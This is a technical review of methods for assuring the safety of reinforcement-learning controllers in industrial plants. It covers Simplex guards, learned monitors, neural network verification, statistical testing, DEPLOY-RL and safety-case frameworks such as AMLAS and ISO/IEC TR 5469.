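In the original Simplex design, once the backup controller takes over, it stays in control until someone re-enables the other controller. This is safe, but one bad action can leave the plant performing worse for days. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues) adds a rule for handing control back to the policy and a way for the policy to learn from its mistake.

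While the backup runs the plant, the policy keeps proposing actions, but the plant doesn't execute them. A simulation predicts each action's effect one step ahead. The learning algorithm penalises actions that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable set and rewards those that would have performed well. The policy regains control when a simulation shows that it won't trigger the guard again soon or, in a simpler version, when the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. Because the guard stays in place, a bad update can reduce performance but can't make the plant unsafe, provided that the plant model is right.

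Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. The guard stepped in during 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 small updates. They then ran the old and new policies without a guard from the same 1,000 starting points. Runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, presumably because the guard-triggered updates concentrated on situations the rover actually met.

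A simulated artificial pancreas gave a clearer result, though one that was easier to achieve. The guard had to act early because the backup could only turn off the insulin pump, and nothing in the system could counteract an overdose. The researchers had deliberately undertrained the policy, which initially reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, but in none after 61 updates.

Their most useful finding for developers concerns training with a guard. In a simulated pendulum-balancing task, they trained some policies by replacing each unrecoverable action with the backup's action and learning only from the replacement. When tested without the guard, those policies produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs. Policies that were penalized for their own bad action produced none. The ACM article recommends crediting the reward to the shield's action, which keeps the learning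 data consistent, though it also mentions penalties for risky actions. With replacement alone, a policy may never learn what to avoid and may depend on the guard throughout its working life. An operating company would see this as a high rate of interventions.

### Learned monitors

Some researchers avoid needing a plant model by training a second system to predict when the policy will fail. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif et al., 2023) builds such a monitor from the policy's Q-values, its estimates of the reward each available action will eventually bring. The monitor groups states with similar Q-values and records which groups a run has passed through. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, then estimates the probability that the run will end in a safety violation. The researchers train it on earlier runs they have labelled safe or unsafe.

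The monitor was tested on 1,000 runs of each of three simulated tasks. It raised an alarm when the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval reached 50 per cent.

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 |
| Motorway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 |

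The first two results are impressive, although 99 successes out of 99 are still consistent with a miss rate of up to 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A plant is probably more like the third task, because both contain moving objects that the policy doesn't control. In that task, the monitor missed a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. The false alarm rate that Zolfagharian and colleagues report is only 4.8 per cent because it is a share of all the safe runs, which greatly outnumbered the collisions.

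Even a correct alarm may also come too late for a backup to prevent the failure. The researchers let every run continue to its end to score the alarms, and didn't test whether a backup could have taken over in the steps remaining after an alarm. A verified guard acts at a point from which recovery is known to be possible.

The monitor has other limits in a plant. It handles only policies that choose from a fixed list of actions, and it needs more than 200 unsafe runs for each task, which a plant could get only from a simulator. It also relies on the policy's own Q-values, which may look normal when the policy is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar state. Retraining the policy changes those values, so the developer would have to retrain and retest the monitor too, which removes the main advantage of a guard. A learned monitor can still be useful as an extra alarm for trouble that the plant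 model omits, but it can't replace the guard in the safety argument.

### Guards on real machines

Nesti and colleagues built Simplex guards for two physical machines. In both, the neural network and the guard ran on the same chip. A hypervisor, a layer of software that divides a computer into isolated compartments, kept a crash or break-in on the network's side from affecting the guard.

The first machine was a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm. The guard calculated a single number from the angles and speeds, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards falling. The guard switched to a simple linear controller, which steadied the pendulum, and then returned control to the network.

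The team verified the guard less thoroughly than the theory requires. The safety proof depends on predicting the next state, but they checked only the current one because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious. They tested that estimate by simulating points along its edge while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent. They found no point from which the backup failed, but acknowledge that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

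The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor. Its guard cut the speed in stages as a wall or obstacle came closer, then stopped the rover until a person confirmed that it could go on. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard sent a stop command within 100 milliseconds, the time of one laser scan. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's speed commands. The guard slowed the rover in the bends, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without hitting anything.

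The guard's protection at the sides partly relied on the policy. The researchers had set small side margins because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this by arguing that the network could never command more than 1 metre per second. The attack broke that assumption, and one successful run at double that speed doesn't show that the margins are wide enough. A guard meant to work with any policy has to be tested at the highest speed the machine can reach, as the team did for obstacles straight ahead.

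These tests show that a guard can run fast enough on real hardware and work despite imperfect modelling. But the pendulum's state has only four variables, and the rover's guard used only three distances. A guard on a process unit has much more time but must handle far more variables, many of them unmeasured.

### Wrong models and faulty sensors

All the guarantees above hold for the model. In the tank, a worn valve that takes 15 seconds to close lets the level rise 15 cm instead of 10, and the tank overflows by up to 5 cm even though the guard works as designed. Higher pressure in the supply line could also cause an overflow by making the level rise faster. If the level can rise at 2.5 cm per second, the margin has to be 15 cm.

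Engineers can design the guard to account for uncertainty in the plant model. They specify how far the plant may deviate from the model, and the guard accepts an action only if it is safe for every deviation in that range. A wider range requires a larger safety margin. This works for uncertainties that engineers can put limits on, such as closing time, but not for a reaction that the model leaves out.

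Engineers can verify a guard once and keep the proof when the policy changes, but only while the plant stays the same. Fouled pipes and ageing valves affect both the guard's model and the policy, so the operating company has to keep checking the few numbers the safety margin depends on. These checks, such as timing a valve, are much easier than retesting a network.

Even with a perfect model, the guard can act too late if a sensor is faulty. If the level gauge reads 5 cm low, the guard acts 7 cm below the limit instead of 12. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that signals keep arriving and that their values are plausible. A gauge stuck at a normal reading passes both checks, so the guard also needs a second instrument or a way to compare the level with the measured flows. On the rover, the same laser scanner supplied distances to the network and the guard, so one fault could give both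 of them wrong distances.

Many quantities in a plant have no sensor. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers receive the full state, which is realistic for a pendulum but not for a distillation column, where the state includes the composition on every tray. The ACM article says that shields can work with partial information by ruling out more actions, though they become much harder to compute.

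For these reasons, a guard doesn't replace the safety instrumented system. If it runs inside the DCS, the IEC limits on how much risk reduction can be credited to ordinary control apply to it too, even if its proof is complete. It is useful because it makes upsets rarer, so the outer protection layers have to act less often.

### Lost performance and repeated switching

A cautious guard costs money by restricting the policy more than safety requires. The 12 cm rule for the tank assumes a fully open valve, but a policy might top up the tank gently with the valve only a fifth open. Even if it then opened the valve at full speed until the next check, the level would rise by only 1.4 cm before the valve was shut again. A guard that accounts for the valve's position can let the policy use most of the remaining 10.6 cm. Giving guards better information can recover much of the performance they waste,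 but it also makes them more complicated to verify.

Some of the loss comes from the backup itself. Miller and colleagues describe a plant in which the policy could pass safely through a certain state but the backup could not. A Simplex guard never lets the policy enter that state, so the policy may never run. They instead trained a neural network to do the switching, with a large penalty for accidents. In simulated vehicles and aircraft, the network caused no collisions and often used the untrusted controller over 50 per cent more than look-ahead guards, some of which allowed collisions. But their proof of safety applies to the best possible switching rule, which training may not find. Each network also had more than half a million parameters, so engineers who adopted one would again have to verify a large network, which the guard was meant to make unnecessary.

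Repeated switching is easier to deal with. If the guard closes the tank's valve at 288 cm and gives control back at 287, a policy that keeps the tank as full as it can will reopen the valve at once. The level stays safe, but the valve wears out and the flow downstream keeps changing. The usual solution is to set the threshold for returning control well below the threshold for taking it. The pendulum's guard took control at 1 and returned it only below 0.1. A control barrier function largely avoids the problem because its corrections grow gradually. After serious interventions, a plant can require a person to reset the guard. The rover's guard required this after a full stop, and IEC 61511 normally requires it after a safety shutdown.

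Hobbs and colleagues advise against a guard where a simple controller would meet the requirements, or where engineers can test the main controller exhaustively. A guard adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker. The first objection would not apply to the column at Yokkaichi, because conventional control had failed there. With only two valves to move, the column might also be small enough for engineers to check the guard's model of it.

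## The case for proving or testing the policy safe before release

Guards, interlocks and people can all fail, so some researchers would release a policy only after proving that the policy itself stays within its limits, or testing it enough to show how rarely it fails.

People who want a policy shown safe before release disagree about whether to demand proof or accept testing. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verification tool, argues that safety-critical uses need guarantees that testing alone can't give. According to *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), companies widely rely on sampling because it works for large systems. Sampling means trying the controller from many different starting points, and it gives no formal guarantee about the ones nobody tried.

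### Proving a property of the network

Many learned policies are neural networks made of ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. To verify such a network, engineers specify a region of inputs and a rule for the outputs. A tool then proves that the network obeys the rule everywhere in the region, finds an input for which the network violates the rule, or stops without an answer.

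Suppose a tiny network reads the level L of a tank in centimetres and sets the opening of the inlet valve, in per cent:

a = 4 · ReLU(290 − L) − 4 · ReLU(285 − L)

Engineers want a proof that the valve never opens beyond 25 per cent while the level is between 280 and 290 cm. A fast method tracks only the range of each unit's output. The first unit outputs 0 to 10 and the second 0 to 5, so the opening must lie between −20 and 40. This range can't prove or disprove the 25 per cent limit, because the upper bound of 40 combines the first unit's largest output with the second's smallest, and no single level produces both.

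The tool then splits the region at 285 cm, where the second unit switches off. Below 285 cm both units are active, so L cancels out and the opening is exactly 20 per cent. Above 285 cm only the first unit is active, and the opening falls steadily from 20 per cent to 0. The valve therefore never opens beyond 20 per cent, which proves the rule.

Each unit that can switch inside the region may double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. In practice, most units stay either on or off throughout a small region. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that only 7 units could switch in the first pass over a 500-unit controller.

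The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. Its designers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a large table. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) recounts how researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space. Each network has 300 ReLU units. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver that splits cases only when it has to, and used it to check rules such as "if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, advise a turn". Some checks took days, and some never finished.

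Tools have improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 tools attempted 186 checks on the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of about two minutes per check. Three tools settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of the 3,373 checks in the competition's main track.

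The same tool proved all 18 rules for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But each rule covered only small changes to a single image. A plant needs a rule that holds across its whole operating range, so the size of the largest verified network is a poor guide to what tools can prove about a controller.

Verification tools also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 returned at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner returned one such answer. Vibecheck, which came second, returned none, although its developers had written it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a developer can reduce the risk by running two unrelated tools on the same rule.

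### Following the policy and the plant together

A rule about single outputs doesn't show that the plant stays safe, because each action changes the readings on which the policy bases the next one. Engineers have to add a model of the plant and follow both over time. Akinwande and colleagues write one step as

x_{t+1} = x_t + δ · (F(x_t) + B · u(x_t) + ε_t)

where x_t is the state of the plant, δ is the length of the step and F(x_t) is how the plant would change by itself. The policy's action is u(x_t), B determines which parts of the state it affects, and ε_t is any disturbance within stated limits.

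Engineers choose a region of starting states. A verification tool then calculates a set that contains every state the plant could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets touches an unsafe state, the tool has proved the plant safe for that number of steps, provided its model of the plant is right.

The exact sets quickly become too complicated to store, so the tool encloses each one in a simpler shape, such as a box. The box includes some states that the plant can't reach, the next box has to allow for those too, and the excess grows. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, says that early methods often suffered badly from this. When an oversized box touches an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, and the policy may still be safe. The tool can retry with smaller starting regions, or track how the variables depend on one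 another from step to step.

Bak and Tran checked the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network by working backwards from near-collisions. They rounded the two aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds to a grid, so that a computer could run the network on every combination. They then traced the paths that could have led to each near-collision, second by second, to see whether any began with the aircraft safely apart.

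The assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every instruction and another aircraft that only flew straight. Collisions still occurred with the original, unrounded networks. A safety proof succeeded only for the rounded version, and only over a narrower range of speeds. The networks that pass 139 of the 186 single-output checks can therefore still steer an aircraft into a collision.

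This method only runs the policy, without analysing its internal structure, so it works for a policy of any size or type. Like shields, it is limited by the number of variables.

### How large a controller tools can handle

Akinwande and colleagues tested their tool, CLIPPER, on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for complete control loops, and it produced a result for ten. In four of those, the safety requirement was false, and the tool calculated the reachable sets without proving anything safe. The table shows the other eight problems.

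| Problem | State variables | Units in the network | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | Proved in 0.5 seconds |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 300 | 20 | Proved in 0.7 seconds |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 192 | 30 | Proved in 3.5 seconds |
| Car reaching a target | 4 | 500 | 50 | Proved in 79 seconds |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 30 | Proved in 865 seconds |
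| Same robot, training for robustness | 4 | 128 | 30 | Proved in 106 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | Inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | Inconclusive |

These controllers are small, and the proofs cover short periods. For a policy that makes one move a minute, 50 steps last less than an hour. The quadrotor's network was harder to verify than the car's even though it is smaller, so size isn't the only difficulty. The two robot controllers have the same structure, but CLIPPER took eight times as long to verify the one with ordinary training. Because training can affect verification time this much, a developer who wants a proof should plan for it before training starts.

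This method cannot yet verify larger networks. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the limit at hundreds of neurons and calls direct verification of planners with millions intractable. The paper instead lets the large network propose a path and verifies only a small controller that follows it. This arrangement resembles supervisory control in a plant.

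Simple physics sometimes helps more than analysing the network. Akinwande and colleagues also examined an emergency-braking controller that works from camera images. Earlier researchers had divided its operating range into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them neither proved safe nor shown to fail. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, apparently nearly all by calculating how far the car could travel under the weakest possible braking, without analysing the network.

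A certificate can extend a proof to unlimited time. Engineers supply a function that marks out a safe set, such as the h of a control barrier function, and the tool proves that the policy never takes the plant out of the set in a single step. It follows that a plant that starts in the set stays there for any number of steps. Ladner and colleagues report 12 such checks on control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12, proving six certificates and refuting six.

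As of late 2026, a developer may be able to prove a policy safe if it controls one or two loops with a handful of state variables. If the proof takes seconds or minutes, the developer can repeat it after every retraining. Developers have to rely on testing for a policy that controls a whole process unit with hundreds of variables.

### What failure-free hours show

The simplest test is to run the policy and count failures. The bound of 3/T on the rate of upsets at Yokkaichi comes from the probability of no failure in n hours, which is e^(−λn) if failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. Setting that probability to 0.05, for 95 per cent confidence, gives

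λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Hours without a failure | Upper bound on failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 840, the length of the first test at Yokkaichi | 0.0036 | 280 hours |
| 35,000, about four years | 0.000086 | 11,700 hours |
| 300,000, about 34 years | 0.00001 | 100,000 hours |

The IEC 61511 limit for ordinary control is one failure per 100,000 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy meets this limit would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of operation without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

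The calculation also depends on several assumptions about those hours. The failure rate must stay constant even as the plant ages. The hours must amount to separate tests, but a thousand hours of steady running mostly repeat the same test. Staff must notice and record every failure. Future conditions must resemble past ones, so a record from mild winters doesn't show that the policy will be safe in a hot summer. The policy must also stay the same. If engineers retrain it, they must start counting hours again from zero unless they can show that the change doesn't matter.

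Running many plants in parallel saves calendar time. Thirty-four identical columns would collect about 300,000 hours in a year, but real columns differ in equipment and raw materials. A simulator running at 1,000 times real speed can cover the same number of hours on one computer in less than two weeks, but the result can be no more accurate than the simulator.

Engineers can also test particular emergencies instead of ordinary hours. By the same rule, n runs without a failure put the probability of failure below about 3/n. To show that a policy handles a loss of cooling safely at least 99 times in 100, a team needs to simulate about 300 losses of cooling without a failure. To show 999 times in 1,000, it needs about 3,000. The runs have to cover the different ways cooling can fail, in realistic proportions.

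### Searching for failures

In random testing, most runs cover conditions the policy handles easily. If a policy fails in one run in 10,000, random testing needs 10,000 runs on average to find the first failure. Search-based testing uses the results of earlier runs to choose more dangerous conditions for later runs.

One such method is adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision avoidance. A second learning algorithm chooses the disturbances at each step of a simulation, such as sensor noise or a sticking valve. It is rewarded for bringing the system closer to failure and penalized for unlikely disturbances, so it tends to find failures that could plausibly happen. A developer can replay each failure to see what went wrong.

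*Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) describes an evolutionary search called STARLA. It scores a set of recorded runs, partly with a model that predicts which are likely to end in an unsafe state. It then combines parts of the most promising runs into new ones and repeats until the simulation budget runs out. The search looks for unsafe states separately from low rewards because a policy can earn a high reward by doing something dangerous. Zolfagharian acknowledges that no testing method finds every violation and pairs the search with a learned monitor called SMARLA.

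A search finds failures efficiently but doesn't measure how often they occur. If 40 of the 200 runs in a search fail, the failure rate in the plant isn't 20 per cent, because the search selected the worst conditions it could find. The rule of three also doesn't apply to a search that finds no failures, because its runs weren't a random sample of the plant's conditions. A developer who needs a failure rate has to correct for how the search selected its runs, or do new runs under randomly sampled conditions.

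### DEPLOY-RL

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) combines a search with a statistical guarantee. The method takes a finished policy and returns one of three decisions: deploy, reject or abstain. If it abstains, the plant keeps using a conventional controller.

The decision depends on a "deployment contract", which the parties agree in advance. The contract lists the conditions that the policy must handle and how often each occurs. In the experiments, 70 per cent of the conditions were normal and 30 per cent stressful. The contract also sets the highest acceptable probability of failure in a run (5 per cent) and the permitted risk of a wrong approval (10 per cent), and names the controller that takes over if the method abstains.

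A simulator scores each run between 0 and 1:

f = 1 − (0.5 · v + 0.3 · c + 0.2 · r)

Here v is the rate of limit violations, c measures how bad the worst cases are, and r is the recovery time as a share of the run. A run fails if its score is below 0.8. This is lenient for a plant with hard limits, because a run that spends a fifth of its time outside them loses only 0.1 from its score and can still pass if the other two terms are small.

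The search looks for the boundary between conditions in which the policy passes and those in which it fails. After 50 initial runs, a statistical model predicts the score μ(x) for every untried condition x, with an uncertainty σ(x). The next run uses the condition with the highest value of

−|μ(x) − 0.8| + β · σ(x) + γ · w(x)

The first term gives more weight to conditions close to the boundary, the second to conditions where the model's predictions are uncertain, and the third to conditions that are common under the contract. The method uses few runs on boundaries in conditions that the plant almost never meets, because they matter little to the decision. A small neural network, the certifier, estimates the policy's risk from a summary of the search.

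Jang and colleagues tested this on two simulations. One is a company's private model of a paper machine, with 18 sensors and 3 actuators. The paper's weight had to stay within 2 per cent of its target and its moisture within 1.5 per cent, and each run covers eight hours. The other is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a public benchmark since 1993. It has 52 measured variables, 12 that the controller can change and 21 built-in disturbances, and each run covers 48 hours.

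Averaged over both, 4.4 per cent of the policies that DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best of 14 baselines, a method that used an ensemble of neural networks. DEPLOY-RL also gave a definite answer for more policies, 88.6 per cent against 79.8 per cent. The next table compares four methods, each adjusted to give a definite answer for 85 per cent of policies.

| Search method | Approved policies that were unsafe | Simulated runs per policy |
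|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL | 4.8% | 152 |
| Boundary search without the contract term | 7.2% | 185 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 8.8% | 280 |
| Ensemble of networks | 8.2% | 320 |

Jang and colleagues describe the method as about twice as efficient, which is true compared with the last two rows. Compared with an ordinary boundary search, it saves 18 per cent, so most of the efficiency comes from searching near the boundary, which both methods do. The option to abstain seems to matter most for safety. Without it, the share of unsafe policies among those approved rose from 4.4 to 16.4 per cent.

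### What the 10 per cent guarantee is worth

The guarantee comes from conformal risk control, a way of using past errors to set a safety margin. Jang and colleagues took 500 calibration policies and ran each one under fresh conditions from the contract to find out whether it was really unsafe, meaning that it failed in more than 5 per cent of runs. For each policy they calculated

s = max(0, y − p)

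where y is 1 for an unsafe policy and 0 for a safe one, and p is the certifier's estimate of its risk. The score is large when the certifier underestimated an unsafe policy and zero for every safe one. The margin q is the 451st smallest of the 500 scores. The method deploys a new policy if p + q is at most 0.05, rejects it if p alone is above 0.05, and otherwise abstains. If the new policy comes from the same population as the 500, the probability that the method approves an unsafe policy is then at most 10 per cent.

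Suppose only 40 of the 500 policies are unsafe. The other 460 all score zero, so the 451st smallest score is zero and so is the margin. The method then never abstains and always accepts the certifier's verdict. The guarantee still holds, but only because just 8 per cent of the policies are unsafe to begin with. A method that approved every policy without checking any of them would also satisfy it. The same happens whenever 49 or fewer of the 500 are unsafe, so a developer whose policies are mostly safe learns almost nothing from the guarantee.

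With more unsafe policies, the margin can become too strict. If 100 are unsafe, q is the 51st smallest of their scores. The method approves nothing if q exceeds 0.05, so it can approve a policy only if the certifier gave at least 51 of the unsafe ones a risk of 0.95 or more. The guarantee is therefore useful only when unsafe policies are fairly common and the certifier rates most of them as almost certainly unsafe. The published simulations may have met both conditions, since 29.4 per cent of approved policies failed when they came from PPO, a standard training algorithm, with no further safety check.

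The 10 per cent also refers to all the policies that the method examines. If it examines 100 and approves 20, the guarantee allows 10 of those 20 to be unsafe. An operating company wants to know the risk of the policy it is about to install. The measured 4.4 per cent is more informative about that risk, but it is an average over simulations and is not guaranteed.

The 10 per cent limits how often the method approves a bad policy. It isn't comparable to the 10 per cent at the weak end of SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, which limits how often a safeguard fails when the plant needs it. The figure to compare with plant failure rates is the contract's 5 per cent per run. On the paper machine, a policy that fails in 5 per cent of eight-hour runs fails about once every 160 hours, or about once a week. That is 625 times the IEC limit for ordinary control. The comparison is rough, because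 most of these failures would produce bad paper, not danger, and the contract includes more stress than a normal week.

A simpler method may be enough for a limit as loose as 5 per cent. If 59 random runs under the contract all succeed, the probability of failure is below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With 152 runs, the number DEPLOY-RL uses, the developer can draw the same conclusion after up to two failures. A policy that fails in 1 per cent of runs would pass this test about 80 per cent of the time. The test needs neither calibration policies nor a certifier, and it gives a result for the individual policy. Jang and colleagues don't include it among their baselines.

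Calibration, by contrast, takes many simulation runs. Jang and colleagues suggest at least 500 runs to classify each calibration policy, or at least 250,000 for 500 policies. On the paper machine that is two million simulated hours, nearly seven times the 300,000 that would show a single policy to fail less than once in 100,000 hours. A developer can reuse the calibration for later policies only if they come from the same training process. The 500 policies came from 18 combinations of training settings, each repeated with different random starts. A policy that engineers picked as the best of many, or retrained on new plant data, no longer belongs to that population.

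The contract also has to stay accurate. When the researchers made conditions deviate from it by 10 per cent, the share of unsafe policies among those approved rose to 7.2 per cent. At a 30 per cent deviation the share reached 19.4 per cent, and regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2 per cent. They therefore recommend recalibrating as conditions change and running approved policies in shadow mode, in which the policy calculates actions alongside the working controller but the plant doesn't carry them out.

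## The case for a written safety argument kept up through the system's life

A shutdown function depends on working sensors, a guard on an accurate plant model, and a statistical test on future conditions resembling the tested ones. Advocates of the safety case think none of these techniques is enough by itself. They want a written explanation of how the evidence, taken together, supports the safety of a particular plant, and they want it revised whenever the plant or the policy changes.

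### A small safety case for a cooling controller

Suppose a learned policy manages three chillers that supply cooling water to a reactor. It decides how many run and how cold the water should be. The water is normally 8°C, and the reactor can overheat if the water gets warmer than 15°C.

The top claim is that the water exceeds 15°C no more than once in ten years. The context limits the claim to this reactor, these chillers, outdoor temperatures from −10 to 35°C and one version of the policy. Engineers then divide the claim into sub-claims that evidence can support directly.

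| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| With all equipment working, the policy keeps the water below 15°C | 60 simulated years without exceeding the limit | The simulator matches the plant |
| If a chiller trips, the others keep the water below 15°C | A test in which an engineer stopped one of two running chillers and the water peaked at 11°C | At least two chillers are running |
| If the policy stops, conventional control takes over | Ten tests in which an engineer disconnected the policy | Staff keep the conventional controller in working order |
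| Staff learn when conditions leave the tested range | Alarms on outdoor temperature and reactor load | The sensors read correctly |

Each row looks sound. By the rule of three, the 60 simulated years put the rate in the first row below once in 20 years, which leaves half the allowance for equipment failures.

The gap appears when someone compares the second row's assumption with the simulation records. To save energy, the policy runs a single chiller about a fifth of the time. If that chiller trips, another takes ten minutes to start. The water warms by one degree a minute, so it reaches 18°C. If a chiller trips about once per year of running time, this happens about once in five years, twice the rate in the top claim. The simulation and the test were both correct, but the simulation included no trips and the engineer ran the test on a day when two chillers were on.

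The operating company can add a rule to the DCS that keeps two chillers running, though this reduces the energy saving. The safety case records the reason for the rule, so an engineer who later wants to remove it can see which claim depends on it. The case also shows which tests to repeat after the policy is retrained. The simulated years need to be run again because they apply only to the old policy, but the chiller test remains valid while the rule is in force.

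### AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's six-stage method for building a safety case during model development. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts these stages in a version called AMLAS-RL, shown in the last column of the table.

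| Stage | What the team does | What reinforcement learning changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which system safety requirements the learned component must meet | Nothing |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translates them into terms that engineers can test on the model | Requirements describe sequences of actions, so they overlap with those for the whole system |
| 3. Data management | Specifies and collects data for training, testing and verification | Three plans replace the three datasets |
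| 4. Model learning | Trains candidate models and picks one | The team also records the reward function |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model or proves properties of it, independently of its development | Tests look for unwanted behaviour that earns a high reward |
| 6. Deployment | Connects the model to the system, tests realistic scenarios and logs errors | The log covers sequences of actions |

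At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template argument, and together these arguments form the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a car's pedestrian braking system, reports that AMLAS produces 34 pieces of evidence.

Two of the deployment rules apply directly to plants. The team has to repeat the stage for every update, and the system has to monitor the assumptions behind the argument while it runs. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector designed for daylight. The car measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark.

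AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the requirements for the wider system are correct. For the chillers, it would take the 15°C limit as given. The guidance also doesn't develop the argument that a test platform represents the real system, and it refers readers elsewhere for how to argue that observed behaviour stays safe in operation. An operating company will therefore need more than AMLAS to keep its safety case current.

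### A worked example with reinforcement learning

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. A control policy's individual actions have no known answers, so Imrie and colleagues set requirements for whole runs.

A reinforcement learning policy has no fixed training dataset, because the simulator generates data as the policy explores. AMLAS's data requirements therefore apply to the simulator, which has to reproduce the real dynamics and cover the operating range. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, so they can't tune the policy to the final tests.

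The researchers tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones. A hazard study had found that spending a total of about 20 time steps in the zones during a mission could endanger the cargo.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
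| Reached the goal before energy ran out | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 in a mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed the developers' tests but failed to meet two of the three requirements when the verifiers started the vehicle 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advised returning to stage 3 to revise the plans. The method is meant to let a separate team find weaknesses like this one, which random trials had not revealed.

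The evidence on the first two requirements is weaker than it looks. In the developers' trials, the vehicle reached the goal only two more times than required, and a policy with a true success rate of 59 per cent would do at least that well 23 per cent of the time. Near the obstacle, the vehicle fell short of the requirement with 144 successes in 250 trials, but this could just as easily be due to chance.

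A larger problem is that the requirement limits every mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but both teams checked only the average. If half the missions spent no time in the zones and the other half spent 31 steps there, the average would be 15.5 steps, but half the missions would exceed the limit.

The verifiers also built a simplified probability model of the vehicle from 5,000 more trials and analysed it with a model checker, a program that calculates whether a model has a stated property. The results were close to those of the random trials. But the model's probabilities came from sampled runs, so the analysis wasn't a proof about the policy itself. The published formulas swap the codes for arrival and collision, so as written they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60 per cent of missions. The reported results show that the team checked the intended property, but in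 a real safety case a mistake like this could lead someone to use a correct calculation to support the wrong claim.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

How much a safety case has to show depends on what the learned component does. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that safeguard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. It also gives an example scheme for classifying applications by usage level.

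| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions (A1) or without them (A2) |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety-related system, with the same distinction |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of separation and control of its behaviour |

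The scheme also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology entirely under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify extra methods for the rest. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. ISO/IEC expect deep learning models to fall mostly into Class II or III.

A learned policy that moves valves usually belongs at level C. ISO/IEC's example of that level is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. In layer-of-protection analysis, a poor policy raises the accident rate by making the safety system act more often. At level C, training must finish before use, and Class III technology has no accepted route to approval. At level D, existing methods of risk reduction are enough for any class, and the policy may keep learning while it runs.

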